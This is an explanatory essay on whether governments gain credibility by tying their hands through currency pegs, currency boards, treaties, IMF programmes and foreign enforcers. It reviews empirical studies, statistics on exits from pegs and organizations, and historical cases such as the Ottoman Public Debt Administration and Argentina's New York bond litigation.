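Italy's inflation averaged 14.5 percent from 1972 to 1985 and 4.5 percent from 1986 to 1999, when Italy mostly pegged the lira to the German mark. But inflation also fell in Germany, the anchor country, from 4.6 to 2.1 percent. Oil prices had dropped and central banks in many countries had become stricter, so the peg cannot have caused all of Italy's improvement.

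Arvai and Gabriel try to separate the effect of pegging from such influences, using 282 moves to a more fixed exchange rate in 170 economies between 1950 and 2019. They first estimate how likely each country was to peg in a given year, based on its recent inflation, its growth and an index of its credibility. They then give extra weight to surprising cases. A country that pegged despite only a 20 percent chance of doing so counts five times (1/0.2), while one that pegged with an 80 percent chance counts 1.25 times. Countries that unexpectedly didn't peg also get extra weight. This makes the two groups more alike in the factors used for the estimate.

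On this method, pegging lowers inflation by about 2.6 percentage points a year, and the effect persists. In the same data, inflation averaged 11.9 percent under floating rates and 4.8 percent under pegs, a raw gap of 7.1 points. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that well over half of the apparent benefit of pegging comes from differences between the countries that peg and those that float.

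Which countries benefit most is less clear. Arvai and Gabriel write in their abstract that less credible countries gain more, as the theory of borrowed credibility predicts, but they write the opposite in a passage of their introduction. Their credibility index is also based mainly on inflation, so the countries it rates as less credible are largely those with high inflation, and high inflation has further to fall under any policy.

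Stricter commitments, such as currency boards, seem to work better. *Are Currency Boards a Cure for All Monetary Problems?* (Enoch and Gulde 1998) reports a study of all IMF members over more than 25 years, in which a currency board lowered annual inflation by about 3.5 points. Currency boards also did better than other fixed exchange rates. The gain remained when *Currency Boards* (Ghosh 1998) accounted for the possibility that low-inflation countries were more likely to choose a currency board.

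In a later version of this research, *Currency boards*, Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2000) divided the gain into a discipline effect and a credibility effect. Prices rise roughly as fast as the money supply outgrows people's demand for money. If supply grows by 8 percent a year and demand by 3 percent, inflation is about 5 percent. If a currency board then cuts money growth to 6 percent, inflation falls to about 3 percent, which is the discipline effect. If people also trust the currency enough to hold more of it, so that demand grows by 5 percent, inflation falls to about 1 percent. This further fall is the credibility effect. Ghosh and his colleagues found both effects, which is some of the most direct evidence that tying hands changes what people believe.

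The sample was small, however. Only 14 countries and territories had currency boards in 1998, and six of them were Caribbean islands that shared one central bank. Enoch and Gulde also wrote that no crisis had yet forced a country off a currency board, but Argentina's collapsed three years later. Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues returned to the question after that collapse in *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* (2008). They still found significantly lower inflation under currency boards, with no clear sign of slower growth or a much greater risk of crisis. But with so few cases, one more collapse could considerably change the estimate of that risk.

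The evidence is more mixed for ordinary pegs, which are far more common than hard ones. *Exchange Rate Regimes and Inflation* (Bleaney and Francisco, 2003) examined developing countries from 1984 to 2000 and found that currency boards and shared currencies reduced inflation and money growth, but found no evidence that pegs a government can easily adjust did the same. Other research, which measures how stable a currency is against those of all its trading partners, finds lower inflation under softer pegs as well.

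Studies also disagree about growth. Arvai and Gabriel estimate that output is 4.8 percent higher five years after a country pegs. Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Federico Sturzenegger found in 2003 that developing countries with less flexible exchange rates grew more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues found faster growth under currency boards but thought this might only be a rebound, because countries often adopt currency boards at the bottom of a slump, as Argentina did in 1991. Timing probably matters a good deal, since a study that follows countries for five years after they peg will capture the rebound and may miss a later recession.

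### Announced and actual pegs

Governments do not always follow the exchange-rate policy they announce, so Levy Yeyati and Sturzenegger classified countries by what their exchange rates and reserves actually did. In a 2001 study of 154 countries, they found that pegs in developing countries were associated with lower inflation only if they had lasted at least five years. Shorter pegs were associated with slower growth. This might mean that credibility takes time to build, but it could also be another selection effect, because governments that control inflation well are better able to maintain a peg.

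Alberto Alesina and Alexander Wagner found in 2006 that countries with poor political institutions often abandoned the currency pegs they had announced. Countries with good institutions tended to keep their currencies steadier than they had promised, perhaps to show that they were not like the first group. If so, the governments with the most to gain from borrowed credibility are also the ones that most often break the commitments meant to provide it.

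An official announcement may still add credibility. Guisinger and Singer (2010), in *Exchange Rate Proclamations and Inflation-Fighting Credibility*, argue that official declarations are important signals of a government's intentions, even though governments often do something else. Atish Ghosh, Mahvash Qureshi and Charalambos Tsangarides reported in 2014 that inflation was lower when governments with fixed exchange rates had formally promised to keep them fixed than when they had not. This is fairly good evidence for tying hands, because the policy is the same in both cases and only the promise differs. However, a government may be more willing to make a formal promise when it already expects to keep it.

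Whether a peg helps also depends on the alternatives at home. *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* argues that independent central banks reduce inflation more where several political actors can block a change, and its cross-country tests support this. The tests also suggest that pegs are particularly useful where citizens have trouble telling how much the government is to blame for inflation. This fits Herrendorf's point that anyone can check an exchange rate.

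### Borrowing under the gold standard

Before 1914, most of the world's governments borrowed in London, so economists can compare the interest rates they paid. In 1996, Michael Bordo and Hugh Rockoff did this for nine countries outside the European core, including Argentina, Canada and Spain. They called the gold standard a "good housekeeping seal of approval", because countries that kept to it paid roughly 0.4 percentage points less on their bonds. But Canada and Australia, two of the countries that kept to it most faithfully, were part of the British Empire, and that may itself have reassured lenders.

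Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick later studied a much larger sample of almost 60 independent and colonial borrowers from 1880 to 1914. In *The "Thin Film of Gold"* (2012), they found that adopting gold lowered borrowing costs in developed countries but not in poor ones. They concluded that investors in poor countries worried less about a government's temptation to inflate than about wars, revolutions and collapsing export prices, which a monetary rule does little to address.

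Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier measured more directly whether investors believed governments would stay on gold. For governments that had issued both kinds of bond, they compared yields on bonds payable in gold with yields on bonds payable in local currency. Because the same government stood behind both, the difference mostly reflected investors' fear of a devaluation, and it would have been close to zero if they had fully trusted the promise to stay on gold. In 2015 they reported that the gap still averaged at least 2.2 percentage points five years after a typical emerging economy had joined the gold standard, while France and Germany showed no such persistent gap.

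Ron Alquist and Benjamin Chabot reached a similarly skeptical conclusion in 2011, using more than 55,000 monthly bond returns. After adjusting for general movements in the British market, they found that investors did not earn systematically higher returns on bonds from countries off gold. Returns on those bonds should have been higher if the countries had to pay extra for being less trustworthy.

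The later studies deserve more weight than Bordo and Rockoff's because they use more data and better controls. We should also expect a small effect, because poor countries' foreign debts were mostly payable in gold or sterling already. Inflation at home could not reduce those debts, so lenders mainly had to fear default. The same was true of Argentina's dollar debts in the 1990s.

### Government bonds before and after the euro

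In the mid-1990s, Italy paid about 5 or 6 percentage points more interest than Germany on ten-year bonds. By the time the euro began in 1999, the gap was well under half a point. For about a decade, this looked like one of the clearest successes of tying hands. In late 2011 the gap passed 5 points again, although Italy was still in the euro and its inflation was low.

Barta, Baccaro and Johnston (2022), in *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, attribute the reversal to what lenders feared at the time. They studied bond yields in 23 developed countries from 1980 to 2017, repeating the analysis for successive periods to see when investors' concerns changed. Until the late 2000s, a rise in inflation pushed up yields in countries with floating exchange rates, and to a lesser extent in countries with pegs, but not in members of the monetary union. Investors evidently believed that a single member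 could not inflate its debts away.

From the mid-2000s, investors began to charge euro members higher interest rates for high public debt and for spending on benefits such as pensions. Countries with floating currencies paid a similar penalty only for a while, around the start of the financial crisis. Like Argentina before 2002, a euro member cannot devalue its way out of a slump. This protects investors from devaluation but may make the country's debt harder to repay.

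The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji offered a complementary explanation in 2013. They found that much of the rise in the weaker members' yields in 2010 and 2011 had little to do with changes in their debts, and that countries with similar debts but their own currencies escaped it. They thought investors feared that other investors would sell, as in a self-fulfilling attack on a currency peg. The governments' credibility had come to depend on what the ECB, as enforcer, would do for them. Yields fell sharply after the ECB's president promised in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, which fits this explanation.

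Barta and colleagues go further and suggest that the case for tying hands is becoming obsolete in rich countries because inflation no longer worries investors. Their data end in 2017, and euro-area inflation passed 10 percent in 2022, so this conclusion now looks premature. Their more general point, that a commitment helps only if it addresses what lenders fear, is easier to accept.

### Investment treaties

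Early research on investment treaties often found large benefits. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess studied up to 119 developing countries from 1970 to 2001. They estimated in 2005 that a country whose number of treaties was one standard deviation above the average would receive 44 to 93 percent more foreign investment than an average country. But Mary Hallward-Driemeier had found little effect in 2003, using investment flows between pairs of countries.

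A country that signs many treaties is often opening up its economy in other ways, for example by selling state companies or cutting taxes on foreign firms. Investors already interested in a country may also press their own government for a treaty with it. Either would make investment rise around the time of signing even if the treaty did nothing. When Emma Aisbett corrected for this in 2007, the strong positive relationship between treaties and investment disappeared, much as the effect of Article VIII shrank in von Stein's analysis.

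Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined more than 2,000 estimates from 74 studies in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021). They concluded that the effect is small enough to treat as zero. Pooling results helps correct for journals' tendency to publish striking findings, but it cannot fix the poor handling of selection in many of the original studies.

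An average near zero may also hide benefits in some industries. Liesbeth Colen, Damiaan Persyn and Andrea Guariso found in 2016 that treaties attracted investment mainly in sectors where companies must put a lot of money into assets they cannot move, such as utilities. The theory predicts this, because a government has most to gain from breaking its promise after a foreign company has built a power station. A company that makes clothes can threaten to leave, so it needs a treaty less. Honduras may therefore have some reason to hope that rejoining ICSID will bring in investment in energy and infrastructure, but the general evidence gives little reason to expect much more investment overall.

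### IMF programmes and private capital

The IMF has long hoped that its loans would encourage private investors to lend too, because its conditions make a government's reform promises more believable. Early studies mostly found that the loans did not have this effect. The political scientist Nathan Jensen estimated in 2004 that countries under IMF agreements attracted about 25 percent less foreign direct investment than similar countries without them, even after he adjusted for the kinds of countries that sign.

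Such corrections depend on their assumptions, and *Stigma or Cushion?* (2020), by Kai Gehring and Valentin Lang, takes a different approach. The IMF approves more programmes when it has plenty of money to lend, especially for countries that borrow from it often. Some countries therefore enter programmes partly because of the IMF's finances rather than their own troubles. Using such cases from 1987 to 2013, Gehring and Lang found that the apparent damage to a country's creditworthiness disappeared and that programmes could even improve it. Selection had made IMF programmes look worse for credibility than they were, whereas it had made treaties look better. But a better credit rating may partly reflect the IMF's money, since a new loan makes a government less likely to default whether or not anyone believes its promises.

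Other work suggests that private lenders respond to who is borrowing and when. Molly Bauer, Cesi Cruz and Benjamin Graham found in 2012 that IMF agreements brought more foreign direct investment to democracies but not to authoritarian states. In a 2006 study of bonds issued by developing countries, Ashoka Mody and Diego Saravia found that IMF programmes helped most when investors expected real reform and the economy had not yet deteriorated badly. By that standard, Uruguay in 1990 was a much better candidate than Argentina in 2001, although Argentina needed the IMF's endorsement far more.

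## Exit statistics: how often nations leave and what it costs them

A commitment can make a government credible only while the government keeps it. Countries usually stay in international organizations for decades, but half of all currency pegs break within about two years. The damage from leaving also varies considerably and tends to be greatest for countries that leave a peg late.

### Treaties and organizations

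The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every withdrawal. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had any withdrawals.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, also used UN records but counted only cases where one state leaves and the others remain bound. Schmidt found 572 such exits and 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or one exit for every 130 ratifications. Helfer's total includes many routine exits, such as leaving an old labour convention after ratifying its replacement. This probably explains much of the gap, and it makes Schmidt's lower rate a better guide to how often governments abandon a commitment.

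*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year worldwide, with no rise in recent years. Formal organizations are those with a founding treaty, a permanent staff and at least three member states. According to Good Authority, 127 countries have left at least one organization, but only 90 of the 534 organizations have lost a member. Earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the chance that a given member leaves a given organization in a given year at about 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500.

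About half of the countries that leave come back. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and returned the next year. Several communist states left the World Health Organization around 1950 and later rejoined, and both sides agreed to treat the gap as a temporary absence. Threats to leave are far more common than exits, and governments carry out only about one in ten of these threats. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower postal costs and dropped the threat.

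### Who leaves

A country is more likely to leave an organization when its policies have drifted away from those of the other members, or when its power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both findings as bargaining, because they think countries leave mostly to force a change in the rules. A country whose policies differ from the others' has little chance of winning an argument inside the organization, and a declining country will have even less influence if it waits. Bargaining would also explain why so many countries return.

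A powerful member's exit can lead others to leave. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. Nationalism is a more disputed cause. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no general link between nationalist or populist governments and withdrawal, but Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism does matter.

They also find that countries are no more likely to leave organizations that have more authority over their members. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a strong outside enforcer, but it may partly be a selection effect, since governments think harder before joining a body that can overrule them. Such bodies also tend to offer members more. A country that leaves the World Bank gives up loans and influence, but it would lose much less by leaving the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

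### How long pegs last

Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, followed 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They counted a currency as pegged in a given year if its official month-end rate stayed within a ±2 percent band all year. They found 398 unbroken spells of pegging, which lasted 4.7 years on average. The median was only two years because many pegs broke almost at once, while a few that lasted for decades raised the average.

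| Years the peg has already lasted | Chance that it lasts another year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |

A peg that survives its first few years is thus fairly unlikely to break in any given year after that. The table is consistent both with pegs growing stronger with age because people come to rely on them and with weak pegs breaking first.

The median length of a peg also depends on how a peg is defined. Klein and Shambaugh treat a devaluation as the end of a peg even if the country immediately fixes a new rate. The median rises to five years under a method that ignores one-time devaluations and leaves out single-year pegs. It is eight years in data from Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who judged exchange rates over five-year windows.

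Countries often return to pegging, and about half of all floating periods end within two years. But if the new peg is 30 percent lower, people who saved in the currency at the old rate have lost money. Frequent returns to pegging show that governments like fixed exchange rates, but they don't show that governments keep a promise to hold a particular rate.

Klein and Marion (1994), in *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*, studied pegs in sixteen Latin American countries and Jamaica from 1957 to 1991. The likelihood of a devaluation depended on the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are relative to foreign ones, on how open the economy was to trade, and on changes of government, both regular and irregular. A new leader can presumably blame the devaluation on the previous leader, which makes leaving the peg less politically damaging.

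### Ten, fifty and a hundred years

Of the countries with a peg in any given year, 81.57 percent still had it the next year. If that rate stayed constant, a peg would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.8157^10). The table shows the same calculation for other yearly rates, including the 99.96 percent implied by the figures for international organizations.

| Chance of lasting each year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
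|---|---|---|---|
| 81.57% (currency pegs) | 13% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 700 million |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.96% (memberships) | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |

Small differences in the yearly survival rate become large over a century. A commitment with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year is more likely than not to fail within a hundred years.

At a constant exit rate, 36 percent of pegged countries would still have their pegs after five years, but 55 percent actually did. The likely reason is that the average rate mixes fragile pegs with durable ones. Suppose half of all pegs have a 60 percent chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 99 percent chance. The average survival rate in the first year is 79.5 percent. If that rate stayed constant, only about 10 percent of pegs would be left after ten years and almost none after a hundred. With the two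 groups, about 45 percent would be left after ten years, nearly all of them durable, and 18 percent after a hundred.

Over a century, the error can also be in the opposite direction. The formula treats each year as independent, but a depression or a world war can end many commitments at once. Klein and Shambaugh's data cover 32 years, all after the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied the main currencies to the dollar.

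The enforcer may not last either. More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer exist, so a membership's real chance of lasting a century is well below 96 percent. Bulgaria's currency board was originally anchored to the Deutsche mark and had to switch to the euro when the euro replaced the mark.

### What leaving costs

Output often falls after a peg breaks, but not always. Poonam Gupta, Deepak Mishra and Ratna Sahay examined 195 currency crises in developing countries between 1970 and 1998 and found that more than two fifths were expansionary. In the early 2000s, Barry Eichengreen and Andrew Rose estimated that countries that failed to fend off an attack on their currency lost about 3 percent of output over the following year relative to those that succeeded. Some of that difference probably arises because pegs are harder to defend in weak economies.

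Currency pegs that last longer tend to end in sharper exchange rate swings. Klein and Shambaugh ranked every country's years by how sharply its exchange rate moved. Of the 57 pegs that broke after more than five years, 31 (54 percent) gave way to a year in the top 5 percent, compared with 18 of the 173 pegs (10 percent) that broke after one year. However, more than a dozen African countries devalued together against the French franc in January 1994, after decades at the same rate, and that one decision may account for many of the 31.

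Ahmet Asici, Nadezhda Ivanova and Charles Wyplosz also found in 2005 that the longer a peg had lasted, the more likely it was to end in a disorderly way. Joshua Aizenman and Reuven Glick found that the crises that often accompany an exit cost more when the peg is older. They call this a trap, because the rigidity that makes a peg believable at first also keeps a government in it until a large shock forces an exit. In Argentina, for example, trust in the peg had encouraged people to borrow in dollars.

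Countries left the gold standard at different times in the 1930s, which allows a rare comparison of early and late exits. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that European countries that devalued early in the Depression recovered sooner. By 1935, industrial production was above its 1929 level in Britain and Sweden, which had left gold in 1931, but still far below it in France, which stayed on gold until 1936.

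Long pegs break badly but rarely, so a long peg is not necessarily more dangerous than a floating currency in any one year. About 4 percent of the years that followed a pegged year were in the most violent group, compared with about 6 percent of those that followed a floating year.

The best-measured consequence of leaving a treaty is lost cooperation. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, comparing how readily members and non-members ratified other agreements with that state before and after it left. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have, so a member that would have ratified 50 would ratify about 46. The drop was larger when the exit attracted more public attention, and it extended to agreements on unrelated subjects only after exits from security and economic treaties.

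Schmidt found no significant change among countries outside the treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of reputation, because a withdrawal is public and every government can learn from it. Schmidt's explanation is that states react mainly when a promise made to them is broken. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, the other members had expected it but were still angry and tried to punish France.

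If Schmidt is right, a government that breaks a promise to one group can still make credible promises to another, so fear of a bad reputation restrains it less than the theory assumes. But the measure counts agreements without weighing their importance, and leaving a deep commitment can do far more harm, as Brexit suggests.

Good Authority adds that investors and other governments often take an exit as a sign of political risk. That effect is hard to isolate because exits often come with a change of government or other upheaval that would worry investors anyway.

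International organizations usually survive when members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, find no general link between withdrawals and an organization's collapse, although a founding member's departure can hasten it.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Good Authority counts only six of them as formal organizations. Most of the others are forums, funds, commissions and programmes, and some, such as the United Nations University, have no member states.

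Six is still a lot for the United States, which had previously left 18 formal organizations since 1919 and never more than two in one year. It belongs to about 90, so leaving six would end nearly 7 percent of its memberships at once, compared with the usual 0.04 percent a year. The order did not cover the United Nations as a whole, the World Bank or NATO, where the United States has the most influence.

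Some of these exits may not last. Most organizations require six months' to a year's notice, during which a government can change its mind. The first Trump administration gave notice to the WHO in 2020 and President Biden cancelled it, but a second notice took effect in January 2026. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, on 31 December 2026. It left in the 1980s and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023.

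The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, is closer to an outside enforcer than most of the bodies on the American list. Before 2025, only two of its more than 120 members, Burundi and the Philippines, had left. South Africa and The Gambia gave notice in 2016 but cancelled it within months. South Africa did so after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and The Gambia after a change of president.

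Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, with the exit due to take effect a year later. Two months earlier, it had hosted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite the court's warrant for his arrest. In September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving immediately, although the court's statute requires a year's notice. They had already left the West African bloc ECOWAS, which had suspended them after coups.

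Leaving the International Criminal Court does not end its authority over crimes committed while a country was a member. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, six years after he withdrew the country. The court has no police, so it relied on the government of Duterte's successor, who had fallen out with the Duterte family.

### What the counts miss

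Formal counts omit many exits, even open ones. The figures for organizations exclude withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the hundreds of investment treaties that governments have ended. Helfer's figures exclude withdrawal notices that were cancelled before taking effect, even when states had already got what they wanted by threatening to leave.

Exit statistics hardly capture quiet exit. The United States is not counted as having left the World Trade Organization because it is still a member, but it has blocked the appointment of judges to the organization's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the ruling pending. The United States has also paid its UN dues late or not at all. The political scientist Julia Gray calls this kind of behavior "zombie internationalism",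 in which treaties and institutions remain but countries act as if they did not.

Helfer asks why a government would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat without being caught. One reason is that leaving is lawful, so the other members cannot punish it as a breach. Another is that announcing an exit pressures them to change the rules. A government that wants neither advantage has little reason to leave publicly, so recorded exits probably overrepresent governments that stood to gain from publicity.

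Klein and Shambaugh avoid part of this problem by looking at how exchange rates moved rather than what governments declared. Their method would still have missed a quiet exit like Ecuador's under Correa, which did not show in any exchange rate.

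## Historical comparison: when enforcers could act without the bound nation's consent

Governments can leave most commitments, openly or quietly, because the outside enforcer works partly through the government it is supposed to restrain. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the underlying argument in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because a ruler who can make laws can also repeal any that trouble him.

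Hobbes's argument about a ruler's own laws also applies to promises that a nation gives an outsider to enforce. If the state can dismiss the outsider whenever it likes, it is still bound only to itself. McCallum made much the same point about contracts with central banks. An outside enforcer can bind the state only if it can still act after the state has changed its mind. The enforcer may depend on that state for five things.

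An outside enforcer needs information about whether the state is keeping its promise, which the IMF gets largely from the borrower's own officials. It needs personnel to carry out its decisions, as the EU needs national judges. It needs money, which members can pay late, as the United States has done at the UN. Its decisions need legal recognition, without which an investor cannot collect an arbitration award. Some enforcers also need force. The International Criminal Court could not have detained Duterte without the Philippine police. A state that controls even one of these resources can often stop the enforcer, but several enforcers since the nineteenth century have supplied most of them themselves.

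### Foreign tax collectors in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire defaulted on its foreign debts in the mid-1870s. In 1881 the sultan issued the Decree of Muharrem, which gave a council of creditors control of several taxes until the empire had paid off the debt. The government accepted this arrangement partly to avoid a commission that the European powers had proposed. Foreign bondholders, banks and a chamber of commerce chose six of the council's seven members. The council's agency, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, ran the salt monopoly and collected taxes on stamps, spirits, fish and silk. The money never passed through the treasury, so the finance minister could not divert it.

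Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010) finds that Ottoman bonds paid 5.7 percentage points more than British government bonds before the administration existed, and 2.1 points more afterwards. The share of face value that the Ottoman government received on its foreign loans rose from 54 percent to 88 percent.

Birdal explains the change with a simple model of lending. Let *r* be the interest a lender can safely earn at home, *p* the chance that the borrower repays, and *k* the share of the loan the lender can expect to recover after a default. The lender breaks even by charging

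(*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*))/*p*

Suppose *r* is 3 percent and *p* is 95 percent. A lender who expects to recover nothing after a default must charge 8.4 percent. If foreign governments are likely to step in, so that the lender expects to recover 60 percent, the rate falls to 5.3 percent. If the creditors' control of taxes also raises the chance of repayment to 98 percent, the rate falls to 3.9 percent.

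Better information probably also explains part of the improvement. The administration published detailed yearly accounts, whereas investors had distrusted the government's own figures. Flandreau and co-authors find that between 1849 and 1875, governments that pledged particular revenues to lenders borrowed more cheaply, even though lenders had no legal way to seize those revenues. The pledges helped because they described a government's income and let lenders monitor it. A debtor could therefore gain some credibility by disclosing its finances, without giving anyone power over its taxes.

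The administration depended on the Ottoman state more than its powers suggest. Of its 5,704 staff in the first year, only 88 were foreigners. Edgar Vincent, who represented British, Dutch and Belgian bondholders on the council, thought it dangerous to use foreigners to levy heavy taxes, citing the recent uprising in Egypt. The administration also relied on Ottoman soldiers to protect its offices. But it paid its staff adequately and on time, which the government often failed to do, and it had some fifty applicants for each vacancy in Constantinople.

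The government often gave the administration more taxes to collect because this secured better terms on new loans. The taxes named in the decree brought in about 13 percent of state revenue in 1903–04 and 17 percent in 1911. Including the taxes added later, the total was much higher. According to 1914-1918-online, in June 1914 the government expected revenue of 28.2 million liras, with about 14 million going to the administration.

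The council also used its position to help European companies. The government guaranteed foreign railway companies a minimum income for each kilometre of track. For example, if the guarantee was 15,000 francs and a line earned 9,000, the state owed the company 6,000. The companies wanted the debt administration to hold the taxes that backed the guarantee. When they quarrelled with the government, the administration usually took their side, and several council members sat on the companies' boards. The railways benefited the empire, though historians disagree about whether the extra tax revenue covered the guarantees.

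Until the First World War, the Ottoman government never formally tried to withdraw from the arrangement. After the empire's defeat, Turkish nationalists set up a rival government in Ankara and built an army that the European powers were unwilling to fight. From March 1920 they took over the administration's revenues in parts of Anatolia. Navaro, in *Ottoman Foreign Debt*, reports that they kept its staff at work and told them to hand over the money, which was easy because nearly all the staff were local.

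The *Lausanne Peace Treaty* of 1923 divided the old debt among the states that now held Ottoman territory. On 5 May 1924, a British minister told parliament that the treaty had not affected the council's rights to its Turkish revenues (Hansard, 1924). Two weeks later, the prime minister reported that Turkey had ordered the last collecting offices to cut their ties with the administration (Hansard, 19 May 1924). The council kept its legal rights but had no one left to collect the taxes. In 1933 the creditors agreed to reduce Turkey's share of the debt from about 107.5 million gold liras to 8.6 million.

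### American officials in Caribbean customs houses

In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would intervene in unstable Caribbean and Central American countries that did not pay their debts. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, find that the average price of these countries' bonds rose by 74 percent in response to the announcement and the actions that backed it. With that increase, a bond that paid $4 a year and had sold for $40 would sell for almost $70, so its yield would fall from 10 percent to under 6. Investors may simply have expected the US Navy to get them paid, even if they trusted the governments no more than before.

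The Dominican Republic was the first test. It was in its fifth year of civil war, and Roosevelt agreed to take over its customs houses only after its president, Carlos Morales, pleaded with Washington. Under the 1905 arrangement, American officials collected the duties, used up to 55 percent for the debt and passed the rest to the Dominican government. They organized a border guard of 118 Dominicans under five American commanders and bought four armed boats to catch smugglers.

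Dominican revenue rose, but Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, doubt that better management was the reason. Rebels had been seizing customs houses for the money, and they stopped once Americans were inside. The rebels then found other money in the countryside, and civil war had resumed by 1912. American troops occupied the country from 1916 to 1924.

Arroyo and Maurer compare eight Latin American countries where American officials took over customs or other taxes with countries where they did not. Revenue declined under American control. They think the Americans disrupted informal ways of getting things done without putting anything effective in their place. In Peru, for instance, officials routinely disobeyed the American in charge of customs and threatened him when he insisted.

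As with IMF programmes, a selection effect could explain this result, because countries in trouble were more likely to get American officials. Arroyo and Maurer try to correct for this by using factors that influenced American involvement but should be unrelated to revenue, such as the sailing distance to New York. But distance also affects trade, which customs officials taxed. They found no significant fall in trade with the United States, which helps their case, but their estimates still seem too uncertain to show that American management itself reduced revenue. The estimates are more convincing as evidence that controlling an office does not mean controlling the people who work there.

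Most of these arrangements were also easy to end, because the Marines would not invade every time a government cancelled one. Ecuador's 1929 constitution took away the American customs director's authority. The Dominican arrangement lasted until 1941, when a treaty returned the customs houses to the dictator Rafael Trujillo's government. By then the United States had renounced military intervention in the region and wanted allies there.

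### Borrowing inside an empire

British colonies had even less freedom to default, because London appointed their governors and could veto their laws. *The Empire Effect* (Ferguson and Schularick, 2006) estimates that between 1880 and 1913 colonies borrowed at interest rates about 1 percentage point lower than comparable independent countries did, and that the advantage was about 1.75 points for poorer colonies in Africa and Asia. Colonial status mattered more to lenders than whether a country was on the gold standard or managed its budget well. An earlier version of the paper concludes that investors treated British rule as a guarantee against default.

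Olivier Accominotti, Marc Flandreau and Riad Rezzik objected in 2011 to comparing colonies directly with independent states. Lenders judged an independent state by its own finances, but a colony's debts rested on British rule, so the same budget deficit could mean different things for each. Part of the colonies' discount may also have come from British law, which from 1900 made it easier for trustees to invest in colonial bonds and so raised demand for them. Other economists object that such research counts cheap loans as a benefit of empire but leaves out imperial violence.

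These criticisms bear more on how to interpret the discount than on whether it existed. Maerean, Pedersen and Sharp (2021), in *Sovereign Debt and Supersanctions in Emerging Markets*, also find that four newly independent Balkan states could borrow more cheaply between 1878 and 1913 by giving up some sovereignty. But Britain had conquered most of its colonies, and their inhabitants had no say in whether a lower interest rate was worth the loss of sovereignty.

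Newfoundland is an exception. It was a self-governing dominion within the British Empire, and by 1933 interest on its debt took more than half of the government's revenue. Its legislature voted to suspend self-government in return for British help with the debt. A commission appointed by Britain ran the country from 1934. Newfoundlanders could not choose their form of government again until 1948, in a referendum that Britain had decided to hold. They voted narrowly to join Canada.

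### Argentina's bonds in New York

An enforcer can act against a country without governing it if it controls something the country has to use. In 1988, for example, the United States could block much of Panama's money because Panama used the dollar. Argentina faced a narrower version of this problem after its 2001 default, because it had issued many of its bonds under New York law and paid investors through banks there.

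In 2005 and 2010, about 93 percent of Argentina's bondholders exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. NML Capital, owned by the American hedge fund Elliott, refused and sued for full payment. It won judgments, but sovereign immunity protected most of Argentina's property abroad. In October 2012, NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release two months later.

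NML had more success with a clause in the old bonds that promised to rank them equally with Argentina's other foreign debt. Judge Thomas Griesa ruled in 2012 that Argentina broke this promise by paying the new bonds and nothing on the old ones. He ordered that if Argentina paid all that was due on the new bonds, it also had to pay NML and the other plaintiffs all that they were due, about $1.3 billion. He also barred banks from helping Argentina pay the new bondholders without paying the plaintiffs.

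The order took effect in June 2014, after the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent $539 million to a New York bank for the holders of the new bonds, but the order barred the bank from passing it on. The court did not need any Argentine judge, official or policeman to block the payment. Argentina defaulted again at the end of July, although it had the money and wanted to pay.

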